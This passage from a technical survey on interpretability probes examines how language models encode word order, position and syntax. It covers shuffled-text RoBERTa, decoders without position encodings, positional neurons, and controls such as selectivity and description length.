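| Runs of four words kept | 66.49 | 85.62 | 65.61 |
| Runs of two words kept | 64.69 | 84.72 | 64.96 |
| Word-shuffled | 57.20 | 79.43 | 56.24 |
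| Corpus-resampled | 57.28 | 80.07 | 65.69 |

The word-shuffled model scores no higher than the corpus-resampled model, which trained on random strings of words. Its 57 percent is therefore not evidence that it learned syntax from scrambled sentences. Both models have word vectors and position embeddings, and these seem to be enough for a score in the fifties when the probe trains on tens of thousands of correctly parsed sentences. The corpus-resampled model comes close to the natural-order model on web text, but that average is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 7.35 points.

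Natural word order adds about nine points on the Penn Treebank, and training on text that only keeps pairs of words together gains most of them. This makes sense if about half of all links join neighbouring words. Sinha and colleagues don't report this probe for the no-position encoder, so their results don't show how much of the 57 percent depends on position embeddings.

Ravishankar and colleagues suspected that the shuffled models did well mainly on short links. They considered the probe that Sinha and colleagues used too much like a parser, so they trained a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix placed between the two hidden states. They then grouped the links in the English Web Treebank by linear distance, from one to five or more, and compared each model with the natural-order model. The word-shuffled model came closest to the natural-order model on links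 between neighbouring words. They attribute this to a bias towards adjacent words, which fits their finding that the word-shuffled model's attention is often strongest between adjacent tokens.

The no-position encoder fell further behind the natural-order model as distance increased, almost in a straight line. But its hidden states are the same whatever order the words come in, so they can't contain linear distance. The trend must come from the words themselves, since short and long links tend to join different kinds of words. A probe score that falls with distance is not evidence that a model represents distance. The same caution applies to the five models that Vigneaux and colleagues compared.

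Vigneaux and colleagues trained a structural probe on the word-shuffled model's input embeddings and on the output of each of its 12 layers. The UUAS was between 8.4 and 9.3 percent at all 13 points, compared with a peak of 81.5 percent for BERT-base. Linear distance had almost no effect. The coefficient on mean log distance shrank from −0.252 to −0.002, and the median R² of the logarithmic curves fell from 0.777 to 0.102. They conclude that the word-shuffled model doesn't recover syntax trees at any depth.

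### Why a score of 9 percent is surprising

A tree on n words links n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a random tree contains any given link with probability 2/n. For 22 words, which is close to the average sentence length in the Penn Treebank, that is about 9 percent. The structural probe on the word-shuffled model therefore does no better than chance.

This also explains why distance has so little effect. A random tree is as likely to include a long link as a short one, so chance alone would produce a flat curve, and the curve isn't separate evidence about the model. The same goes for the ranking of relations. Vigneaux and colleagues point out that set phrases such as "up to" are among the best-recovered relations in BERT but among the worst in the word-shuffled model, as one would expect if they depend on word order. But their comparison set has only 51 such links, of which chance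 would recover four or five, give or take two.

A chance score is hard to reconcile with other evidence that the word-shuffled model's hidden states contain useful information, including word identity. Sinha and colleagues found that a linear probe identified parts of speech in the Penn Treebank with 87.8 percent accuracy for the word-shuffled model and 93.1 percent for the natural-order model. Structural probes benefit from this kind of information. They recovered 26.8 percent of links from ELMo's context-free word vectors, and Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) found in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* that the probes do worse on nonsense words.

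A linear probe also predicted word position from the hidden states, with an R² of 0.60. In a 21-word sentence, this corresponds to a random error of about seven places in the estimated distance between two words, while neighbours are only one place apart. By a rough calculation, a spanning tree built from these estimates would link neighbours only about 16 percent of the time, for a UUAS of around 14 percent, compared with 48.9 percent if a structural probe could read exact positions and link every word to its neighbours. In the final layer, position information alone would therefore raise the score only a little above chance.

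This argument doesn't work for the input embeddings, where position information should be much more precise. Even with random position embeddings, a linear probe's typical error would be under two places, as estimated earlier. By the same rough calculation, the probe would then link about 40 percent of neighbours. Yet the UUAS at the input was no better than in later layers. Before any attention, the hidden state is just a word vector plus a position embedding. Shuffling the training text might make both less useful, but it seems unlikely to remove all the information a probe could use.

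### Possible explanations

The difference between the probes probably accounts for part of the gap. A parser-like probe can treat heads and dependents differently, so it can learn that "the" needs a noun as its head without placing the two words close together. A structural probe has to represent every link as a short distance, which is the same in both directions. If a sentence contains "the" twice, the two copies have similar vectors, and the probe may link them to each other. But this problem is most extreme with context-free ELMo vectors, and a structural probe still scored 26.8 percent with them.

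Their training objectives also differ. The parser-like probe is trained only to pick the right head, while the structural probe is trained to fit the tree distance between every pair of words. If the hidden states contain little information about tree distance, the structural probe can reduce its loss by predicting about the same distance for all pairs, close to the median. Small random differences would then determine the spanning tree, and the score would be near chance even if the vectors contained some useful information. However, linear distance and tree distance have a rank correlation of 0.58 in the Penn Treebank, so a probe that could recover word positions could use them to lower its loss.

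The choice of layer can't explain the conflict, because Vigneaux and colleagues got almost the same result at all 13 points. They trained only one probe at each point, but it is improbable that all 13 runs were unlucky.

Another possibility is a mismatch between tokens and words. Vigneaux and colleagues gave the models normally formatted sentences, then matched the tokens to the treebank's words character by character. Assigning hidden states to the wrong words in this step would remove information about word identity and position at every layer, which fits the uniformly low scores. But they used the same method for GPT-2, whose tokenization RoBERTa adopted, and the probe on GPT-2 scored 77.6 percent. A general fault in the method is therefore unlikely, though a problem specific to the files for the word-shuffled model is possible.

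The score could also be lower because of a problem in loading the model, where random weights might have replaced missing trained ones. Random attention layers alone wouldn't be enough to explain the score, since multilingual BERT still scored 57.4 percent in English with such layers. But Chi, Hewitt and Manning kept the trained embeddings, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen if those were random too. The results for the word-shuffled model contain no direct evidence of a loading or matching problem.

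These explanations are hard to separate because Vigneaux and colleagues compare the word-shuffled RoBERTa with BERT, not with a RoBERTa trained on natural text. The two models therefore differ in training procedure and tokenization as well as in the word order of their training text.

The most useful next experiment would use the same code to train a structural probe on linear distance at the input embeddings of both the natural-order and word-shuffled models, as Limisiewicz and Mareček did for BERT-large. If the probe links neighbouring words in both models, the code works and position is available, so the chance-level score for syntax trees must come from the tree-distance objective or from what shuffling did to the model. If the probe fails for both, the problem is in the procedure or its handling of RoBERTa. If it fails only for the word-shuffled model, the next step is to check whether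 that model's files loaded correctly, because a position probe has already read position from its final layer.

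## Position and order in decoders without position encodings

The word-shuffled model receives a position embedding with every token, while a no-position decoder can get position information only through the causal mask. After a few smaller experiments by others, Haviv and colleagues showed in 2022 that large no-position decoders predict text almost as well as ordinary ones and contain position information in their hidden states.

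### How well these decoders predict text

Haviv and colleagues trained GPT-style decoders on the Pile, a large and varied collection of English text. Each model used learned position embeddings, sinusoidal embeddings, ALiBi or no position encoding at all. The table compares their next-token perplexity (lower is better).

| Parameters | Tokens per text | No encoding | Learned | Sinusoidal | ALiBi |
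|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1,024 | 22.15 | 22.04 | 21.49 | 19.94 |
| 350 million | 1,024 | 16.87 | 16.84 | 16.58 | 15.66 |
| 760 million | 1,024 | 14.29 | 14.21 | 14.04 | 13.53 |
| 1.3 billion | 1,024 | 13.10 | 13.05 | 12.93 | 12.51 |
| 1.3 billion | 256 | 14.98 | 14.94 | 14.84 | 14.65 |
| 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 12.87 | 12.72 | 12.62 | 12.06 |

At 1.3 billion parameters and 1,024 tokens, leaving out position encodings raises perplexity by only 0.05 compared with learned ones. The gap to ALiBi, the best method in every comparison, shrinks from 2.21 to 0.59 as the models grow but widens from 0.33 to 0.81 as the texts get longer. Haviv and colleagues describe the gap to learned embeddings as almost constant across text lengths, although it triples from 0.05 to 0.15 between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

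The result depends on the causal mask. Haviv and colleagues also trained an encoder modelled on RoBERTa-large, using 128-token texts from the same corpus. Its perplexity on hidden tokens was 4.06 with learned position embeddings and 147.18 without them. By contrast, the decoder without position embeddings clearly depends on word order, because shuffling the preceding text made its predictions much worse.

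### A position probe that isn't linear

To look for position information, Haviv and colleagues froze the 1.3-billion-parameter decoders and trained a separate probe on each of their 24 layers. Each probe was a two-layer ReLU classifier with 1,024 classes, one for each position in the text. Its error was the average distance between the predicted and true positions. Always predicting the middle position would give an error of about 256.

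In the first layer of the no-position decoder, the probe predicted position no better than a random baseline. Within four layers it could recover position, and by the middle of the network it did about as well as it did on the decoder with learned position embeddings. It also recovered more from the no-position decoder than from the ALiBi decoder, even though the ALiBi decoder predicts text better, so a good position-probe score is not a sign of a better language model. ALiBi puts distances directly into the attention scores, which makes it less necessary for the model to compute absolute positions.

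The probe's estimates are accurate at the start of a text and become less precise later on. A signal like 1/t would produce this pattern. The loss of precision seems to do little harm to the model's predictions. When Haviv and colleagues split the texts into eight equal parts, the no-position decoder performed as well as the one with learned embeddings, or slightly worse, in every part.

All the decoders lost much of their position information in the final layers. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, found the same loss with a linear probe in a six-layer encoder with learned position embeddings. The probe's R² for a token's position in a 512-token text was 0.99 after the first layer, 0.82 after the fifth and 0.24 after the last. To find the cause, they built an encoder that keeps absolute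 position in 48 separate dimensions. Those dimensions lost position information in the last layer only when the model also used them to predict masked words. The same loss may have lowered the final-layer scores that Ravishankar and colleagues reported for RoBERTa.

Haviv and colleagues used a nonlinear probe, as did Chi and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues. No one seems to have published results from a linear position probe on a trained decoder with no position encoding. The best indirect evidence on how well one would perform comes from individual neurons.

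### Positional neurons

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of decoders with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and learned position embeddings. A neuron here is one number in the middle of a layer's feed-forward network. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either zero or active, and an active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its value, to the token's hidden state.

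For each neuron, they measured how much a token's place reveals about whether the neuron is active. If f_p is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at place p, f is its overall share, and T is the text length of 2,048 tokens, this mutual information is

I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p/f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p)/(1 − f)) ].

A neuron that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second has I = log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues count a neuron as positional if I exceeds 0.05. This threshold is fairly low, since a neuron that is active 66 percent of the time in the first half and 34 percent in the second would just exceed it. They therefore also sorted the neurons by how strong and how regular their patterns are.

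Oscillatory neurons switch on and off several times along the text. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten of them have the same pattern shifted by different amounts, and together they cover every position. Other neurons, which could be called threshold neurons, are mostly active only before or only after a certain position. Still others are reliably on or reliably off in one part of the text, and elsewhere their activity depends on content. Oscillatory neurons are the most common type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, while the larger models have none.

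Voita and colleagues then trained two 125-million-parameter decoders on web text, one with position embeddings and one without. The decoder without them also developed many strongly positional neurons, including threshold neurons, but no oscillatory ones.

A linear probe can estimate a token's position from threshold neurons. Suppose a neuron adds the same vector to every hidden state in the second half of a text and nothing in the first half. A probe that isolates this vector can predict the middle of the correct half for each token, which gives an R² of 0.75. With k evenly spaced thresholds, the neurons divide the text into k + 1 equal segments, and R² is 1 − 1/(k + 1)², or 0.94 for three neurons. The probe can't distinguish tokens within a segment, however, so it would order distant tokens well and neighbours badly. Real neurons vary in how strongly they activate, which would lower these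 figures.

The decoder without position encodings may lack oscillatory neurons because it wasn't trained for long enough. Voita and colleagues found these neurons in the decoder with position embeddings only after 300,000 training batches, not after 50,000 or 150,000. The no-position decoder was also trained for 300,000 batches, but if it learns position more slowly, it might have needed more training to develop the same neurons.

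### How training builds up position

There is good evidence that a decoder without position encodings learns more slowly. Gelberg and colleagues measured how strongly a head's attention favours particular positions. For example, to test whether a head attends only to the current token when processing the fourth token, they multiply its attention on that token by 1 and its attention on each of the other three by −1/3, then add the results. The sum is 1/4 − 3 · (1/3 · 1/4) = 0 if the head attends evenly to all four tokens, and 1 if it attends only to the current one.

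They then calculated how quickly this score could change at the start of training. The gradients for attention to both the current token and the previous one were much smaller in no-position decoders than in decoders with rotary encoding. The gap grew in deeper layers. In line with this, the no-position decoder had a higher loss throughout a training run on 16 billion tokens.

However, a decoder trained with position encodings can later do without them. Gelberg and colleagues trained a decoder with rotary encoding for 14,000 steps, removed the encoding, and continued for 2,000 steps. The model matched the perplexity of one that kept rotary encoding for all 16,000 steps, and it achieved lower perplexity than one that never had position encodings. Weights that work without position encodings evidently exist, and training reaches them more easily when it starts with rotary encoding. Two decoders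 with the same architecture and no position encodings could therefore contain quite different amounts of position information, depending on how they were trained.

Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, used another behavioural test to study distance. They trained eight-layer decoders to copy ten random numbers after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, with a marker token showing where the copy should begin, and then tested them on other delays within the same 256-token texts. All the models were accurate at the training delays. At new delays, the decoder without position encodings was the most accurate and the one with rotary encoding was the least accurate.

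Nevermann and Gros take this to confirm that causal transformers can learn to encode relative positions. But accuracy alone can't establish this, because a model could also succeed at new delays by ignoring distance. A matching marker follows the original numbers, so the model could find that marker by its content and work from there, whatever the delay. The no-position decoder may do well because it relies less on distance than the others, and a distance probe might then recover less distance information from it.

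### Sliding windows and relative distance

Decoders with no position encoding at all are rare in practice, but hybrids have become common. A hybrid alternates between local layers, where each token attends only to the last few hundred or thousand tokens, and global layers, which have full attention and no position encoding. The local layers usually have rotary encoding. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso et al., 2026) explains how the global layers can still favour nearby tokens.

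Suppose a local attention layer gives equal weight to the last w tokens, and their values are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The outputs of two tokens d places apart then average over w values each and share w − d of them, so their cosine similarity is 1 − d/w. For a window of 128 tokens, this is 0.99 for neighbours, 0.5 for tokens 64 places apart and zero from 128 places on. With full attention, tokens 64 places apart have a similarity of 0.97 around position 1,000, which is hard to distinguish from the value for neighbours.

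Under the same assumptions, the squared distance between the two outputs is 2d/w². This is proportional to linear distance within the window, so a structural probe could recover linear distance by rescaling alone. The signal doesn't encode order or absolute position, because the formula gives the same value whichever token comes first, and the same value at position 200 as at position 2,000.

Dawes and colleagues found the predicted pattern in hybrids with 350 million parameters, where it was present before training and grew stronger during it. Attention scores in the global layers were nearly flat at first, because random queries and keys don't respond to the pattern, but early in training they became higher for nearby tokens. Hybrids with no position encoding in any layer also showed the pattern, although those with large windows trained badly. These measurements are averages over many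 pairs of tokens, so they don't show how well a probe could estimate the distance between two particular tokens.

The lack of absolute position also fits an earlier result. According to Dawes and colleagues, Puvvada and colleagues (2025) trained probes that could predict absolute position from decoders made only of global layers without position encodings, but not from hybrids.

### Counting words instead of tokens

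All of these probes use tokens as their unit. Since a word can have several tokens, "the fifth token" and "the third word" are different properties, and a model might encode one without the other. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda tested for word position in GPT-2 Small, which has learned position embeddings. He gave it a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. He then trained a logistic regression to predict a word's position among the seven from the hidden state of its last token after layer 3. The test prompts used words absent from the training prompts.

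The probe clearly worked, although Nanda did not record its accuracy. In his plot, its predictions still tend towards the correct word number when the token position is fixed. This trend is clearest for the first few words and noisier for later ones.

The missing accuracy matters because token position is a strong clue to word number. The k-th word ends on average 2k tokens after the opening, and a calculation over all combinations of word lengths shows that the best guess from token position alone is right 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent by chance. Nanda also points out that if a word's last token begins with a space, the word must be one token long. At a given token position, this makes a higher word number more likely, because more words fit into the same number of tokens when they are shorter. Adding this clue raises the best possible accuracy to 61 percent without counting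 words.

Nanda acknowledges both problems and describes the work as a few hours of rough experiments. The obvious improvement is to compare, for example, third words with fourth words that end at the same token position, with the same number of tokens in the final word. The same test would be especially interesting on a decoder without position encodings, because it has to compute any token position information itself.

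### Order in a list of statements

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, come closest to a linear order probe for decoders with reduced position encoding. They used three models with 665 million parameters and 30 layers, which another group had trained in the same way except for the treatment of position:

- The first has full attention and rotary encoding in every layer.
- The second alternates global layers with local layers that have a window of 128 tokens, and has rotary encoding in all of them.
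- The third is a hybrid with the same alternating layers, but with rotary encoding only in the local ones.

Each prompt lists 20 statements of the form "the hat is in Box B". The probe is a logistic regression that takes the box letter's hidden state from halfway through the network and predicts the statement's place in the list. As a control, another probe predicts which of 82 objects is in the box. Enouen and Galhotra trained each probe on 1,000 prompts, tested it on another 1,000, and repeated this eight times with new prompts.

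| Length of training texts | Model | Place in list (chance 5%) | Object (chance 1.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K tokens | Rotary, full attention | 94.8 | 99.0 |
| 16K tokens | Rotary, with local layers | 91.6 | 98.8 |
| 16K tokens | Hybrid | 82.7 | 99.4 |
| 32K tokens | Rotary, full attention | 94.9 | 99.1 |
| 32K tokens | Rotary, with local layers | 92.7 | 99.0 |
| 32K tokens | Hybrid | 83.9 | 99.5 |

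Adding local layers lowers the score by two to three points, and removing rotary encoding from the global layers lowers it by another nine. In the control, the object can be read from the hybrid's hidden states at least as easily as from the other models', so the hybrid's states haven't become harder to probe in general. The differences are far larger than the variation between repeats, which is at most 0.3 points, but the repeats vary only the prompts. Each design and text length has only one trained model, so some of the gap could be due to chance variation in training.

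Further training on longer texts hardly changed the results. The hybrid gained 1.2 points and remained 11 points behind the first model. These figures don't show how well list order is preserved deep inside a long text, because the probe's prompts stayed short. The whole list has about 140 tokens if each statement takes about seven.

Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the hybrid struggles because its layers with rotary encoding can attend only to nearby tokens. But the list is only 140 tokens long, barely more than one window, and about seven of these local layers come before the probed layer. Each can pass information up to 127 places, so together they could cover the list several times over. Information from the whole list could therefore still reach the probed layer, though the local windows may make the order harder to learn. Enouen and Galhotra predict that smaller windows would make list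 order harder to read, but they leave this for others to test.

The short list may also explain why this probe succeeded with a hybrid model when those of Puvvada and colleagues did not. Until the first window fills, a local layer averages over a growing number of tokens, so early positions differ from one another as they do in an ordinary decoder.

List order is easy to read from the first model even though rotary encoding supplies only relative distances. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces absolute position in rotary decoders to the causal mask and the first token. The first token attends only to itself, so its hidden states are the same in every text that opens with the same token, and it can serve as a fixed reference point for later tokens. Replacing the start token's embedding removed 40 percent of the first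 token's contribution at early positions. Lequeu and colleagues' tests on encoders support the role of the mask. With rotary encoding but no causal mask, a linear probe for absolute position never got an R² above 0.32.

The list probe is not necessarily a linear position probe. All the statements follow the same template, so a statement's place in the list is nearly equivalent to its token position, and the probe could be decoding either.

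The other reason is that a classifier with 20 classes can use signals that a linear regression can't. Suppose the hidden state contains a single number x, which equals x_k at the k-th statement. The classifier can give class k the score 2x_k·x − x_k², which is linear in x and equals x² − (x − x_k)². Since x² is the same for every class, the highest score goes to the class whose x_k is closest to x. The classifier can therefore recover the place perfectly even if x_k is 1/k, which a linear regression for position fits badly. An accuracy of 83 percent shows that a linear classifier can tell most places apart, but not that position lies along a straight line.

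### The order of sentences

A probe can test for the order in which sentences appear in the input or the order in which they make sense. Lequeu and colleagues tested for order of appearance with linear regression on their encoders, using 512-token texts from Wikipedia. The R² for predicting a token's sentence number was between 0.79 and 0.95 in the first five layers of the encoder with learned position embeddings, and at most 0.30 in the one with rotary encoding. These scores are close to those for token position, as expected if the probe estimated sentence number from token position.

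For how far a token is through its own sentence, the rotary encoder reached 0.73, not far below the 0.80 of the encoder with learned embeddings. In the encoder with separate dimensions for position, all of this information was in the dimensions for word content. A model can thus contain good information about a token's progress through its sentence but very little about the sentence's place in the text.

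*Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations* (Chen, Chu and Gimpel, 2019) introduced DiscoEval, a set of tests on the sensible order of sentences. In the sentence-position task, one of five consecutive sentences is moved to the front, and a probe predicts where it belongs. In the sentence-ordering task, the probe judges whether two neighbouring sentences are in the right order. The texts are Wikipedia articles, short stories and scientific abstracts. The model turns each sentence into a vector separately, so position embeddings can't reveal the answer, and the probe has to rely on content.

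The ordering probe has the same form as the order probe for words, with sentence vectors in place of word vectors. It also receives the difference between the two vectors, which adds nothing a linear probe couldn't compute from the vectors themselves. Because the probe is linear, each sentence contributes separately to its output. The probe can learn that a sentence beginning with "These functions" is rarely the first of a pair, but that sentence's contribution can't depend on whether the other sentence mentions functions. High accuracy therefore means that the vectors encode how early or late a sentence seems on its own.

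Lee, Hudson and colleagues (2020) compare several encoders on these tasks in *SLM*. One encoder, CONPONO, is trained partly on a task about the order of nearby sentences (*Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models*, 2020). Their own model, SLM, is trained to predict hidden words and to restore the original order of sentences, which are shuffled in half of the batches.

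| Model | Sentence position (chance 20%) | Sentence ordering (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 38.7 | 58.7 |
| BERT-base | 53.1 | 68.5 |
| CONPONO | 60.7 | 76.8 |
| SLM | 73.4 | 84.5 |

SLM was explicitly trained to restore the order of shuffled sentences, whose words stayed in their normal order. Its high scores show that training can make sentence order much easier to read from a model's vectors, but not that a model picks up sentence order incidentally from shuffled text.

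There seem to be no DiscoEval results for the word-shuffled model, the no-position encoder or any no-position decoder, so the effect of scrambled or unordered training on sentence order is unknown. RoBERTa would be a poor model to start with because, even with natural text, it scores less than nine points above chance on sentence ordering, which leaves little room to measure a loss. Newer benchmarks can't replace DiscoEval here because they don't probe hidden states. *BeDiscovER* (2025), for instance, prompts reasoning models to reorder shuffled sentences and scores their answers.

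## Controls that show when probe accuracy misleads

A probe can score well on order or distance without reading either from the model. It may memorise which words tend to come first, infer a likely position from sentence length, or have so many weights that it learns the task by itself. Several experiments have measured how much these shortcuts contribute, but most dealt with parts of speech or syntax trees, so their controls need to be adapted for word order.

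### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests how much a probe can memorise. Suppose the real task is to label each word with its part of speech. For the control task, the experimenter assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label, such as "verb" for "dog" and "adjective" for "ran", and uses that label wherever the word occurs. No language model can have learned these labels from text, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

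They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, using the 45 part-of-speech labels of the Penn Treebank.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the probe raises its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the extra capacity mostly helps the probe memorise. Dropout, a common remedy that switches off random parts of the probe during training, didn't reduce the memorisation.

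Selectivity can also distinguish models that have similar accuracy. A linear probe scored 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors. With random labels, it scored 65.2 percent on the trained layer and 75.7 percent on the untrained network. Word identity is therefore harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe's success there probably depends more on what ELMo learned about context.

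Researchers still use selectivity. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech labels, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a check on probe accuracy. But selectivity can conflict with other evidence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. It scored 74.5 percent on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

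### A control that suits position

Random labels for words are an awkward control for position because a word doesn't have a fixed position. "The" may be first, fourth and ninth in the same sentence. Giving each word a random number, such as 17 for "the" and 4 for "dog", would only measure how well the probe memorises words. Ravishankar and colleagues already ruled out memorisation by testing their position probe on held-out vocabulary. No probe could predict the random numbers for unseen words, so the control score would be close to zero for any model.

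For links in syntax trees, Hewitt and Liang used a control that depends partly on position. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe therefore has to recognise the word and find the ends of the sentence. A probe on a model with clear position information should do better on this control and so have lower selectivity.

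Their results fit this. With a bilinear probe, the untrained recurrent network scored 79.9 percent on real links and 84.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of −4.3. A recurrent network processes words in order, so even random weights probably mark the ends of a sentence. (For trained ELMo, the table gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 6.6. The text gives 16.7, which belongs to the version with dropout.)

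A better control for position is to renumber the 30 places in a sentence at random, so that place 1 becomes 17, place 2 becomes 4 and so on, and train the same regression on the new numbers.

If the model represents the 30 places as unrelated random vectors, the shuffled numbers are exactly as easy to predict as the real ones. This is because the probe's expected error depends on Σ(y_i − 15.5)², where y_i is the number given to place i, and reordering the numbers doesn't change this sum. The input of an untrained RoBERTa has an estimated R² of 0.96 on the real numbers. It would also score about 0.96 on the control, so its selectivity would be about zero.

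If the model instead represents position as a single number that rises steadily along the sentence, the probe can only fit a straight line to the random numbers, and its R² on the control averages 1/29, or about 0.03. A large gap between R² on the real positions and R² on the random numbers shows that the model arranges positions in order rather than only giving each one a distinct vector. In an encoder with learned position embeddings, that order has to come from training. In a decoder, the causal mask can provide some of it, so an untrained copy is still needed for comparison.

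*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind when probing whether hidden states from step-by-step reasoning help the model reach the right answer. One of its controls gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The second preserves any relation between position and label, so a probe that relies only on position should lose no accuracy.

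An experimenter could run a similar control for tree distance by shuffling the true tree distances among word pairs that are the same number of words apart in sentences of the same length. If a structural probe scored almost as well on the shuffled distances, its original score would mostly reflect linear distance.

### Description length

Another approach is to measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the version called online coding, she sends the labels in blocks:

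1. She sends the first block without a probe, which costs log₂K bits per label when there are K possible labels.
2. Both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. She uses that probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits.
4. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has every label.

The total is the description length. For order, K is 2, so each label takes one bit to encode without a probe. Suppose there are 10,000 labels and a trained probe reduces this to half a bit per label. If the probe needs 100 examples to train, the message takes 100 + 9,900/2 = 5,050 bits. If another probe needs 5,000, the message takes 5,000 + 5,000/2 = 7,500 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needs far more data.

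Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. These results are for the first layer above the word vectors, with description lengths in thousands of bits.

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Length, trained | Length, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 |
| Type of syntactic link | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 |
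| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 |

For parts of speech, the two models' accuracy differs by only 2.1 points, but the random model needs 53 percent more bits. The two measures disagree less than they seem to, because the random model also makes nearly twice as many errors (4.3 percent compared with 2.2 percent).

Results on random labels are a better argument for using description length. On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored higher on random part-of-speech labels (96.3 percent) than on real ones (93.7 percent), but the description length was 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones. Description length was also more stable. When Voita and Titov changed the random seed, the accuracy ranking of ELMo's first and second layers reversed, but their description lengths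 stayed well apart.

No one seems to have measured description length for word order, but the accuracies that Ravishankar and colleagues report for three training sizes allow a rough estimate. Suppose a sender transmits the first 2,000 order labels without a probe, the next 3,000 with a probe trained on the first 2,000 pairs, and the last 5,000 with a probe trained on the first 5,000. If a probe with accuracy a is equally confident about every pair, and its confidence matches its accuracy, each label sent with it takes −a log₂a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits on average.

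The message then takes about 7,500 bits with the natural-order model, 9,450 with the word-shuffled model and 9,980 with the no-position encoder. The word-shuffled model saves about 550 of the 10,000 bits, which is 22 percent of the roughly 2,500 that the natural-order model saves. By contrast, its accuracy advantage at 10,000 pairs is about 70 percent of the natural-order model's. The exact figures would differ for real probes, which are more confident about some pairs than others. Still, order looks much harder to extract from the word-shuffled model than its best accuracy suggests.

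Varying the amount of the probe's training data is useful for the same reason. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) splits the excess error of a linear classification probe into a part that comes from the representation and a part that comes from having too few labelled examples. More labels reduce only the second part, so an accuracy that is still rising as labels are added partly reflects the size of the training set. This was the case for the word-shuffled model at 10,000 pairs.

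### The dispute over simple probes

Researchers usually defend linear probes on the ground that a weak probe can't do much of the work itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a hidden state R,

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R),

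where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. The average cost of a probe's predictions can't be lower than H(T|R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best available probe gives the tightest one, however complex it is. On this view, a probe that "learns the task" has simply found more of the information. They also reject selectivity as a way of choosing probes, because it penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

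They accept an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that training can't add information about syntax if every word in every sentence gets a different hidden state. Such hidden states identify the sentence, so they already contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The hidden states of an untrained RoBERTa with position embeddings therefore contain complete information about word order, as do those of a trained one. The no-position encoder is an exception, because its hidden state for a word doesn't depend on word order.

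So to see what training did to word order in most models, we need to measure how easily a probe can extract it, since mutual information doesn't help. Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction deserves study and call for a precise definition. Description length is a reasonable candidate, though it depends on the type of probe and how the probe is trained.

Their own experiments show that even heavily tuned probes partly measure how easy information is to extract. They trained large probes on multilingual BERT in 11 languages, choosing the best of 50 for each estimate, and compared them with probes on word vectors without context. BERT gave the higher estimate of part-of-speech information in only five languages. In Turkish, its estimate was 4.2 percent lower. Perfect probes could not produce this result, because BERT's hidden states also identify the word.

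By 2026, the debate had shifted from the size of the probe to what a linear probe's success proves. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that even a linear probe can succeed on random features if there are enough of them. In a simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network once the network was about 100 units wide.

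They suggest also running the regression in reverse, to measure how much of the features' variation the property explains. With 1,024 units, the reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for a trained one, and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. Their other experiments used vision models, but the reverse test would suit position well. A probe should recover position very well at the input of an untrained RoBERTa. But if word vectors and position embeddings have equal spread, a straight line in position would explain less than 2 percent of the variation in the input vectors. A low reverse score doesn't rule out a good representation, because position might lie along a curve, as it does in sinusoidal embeddings.

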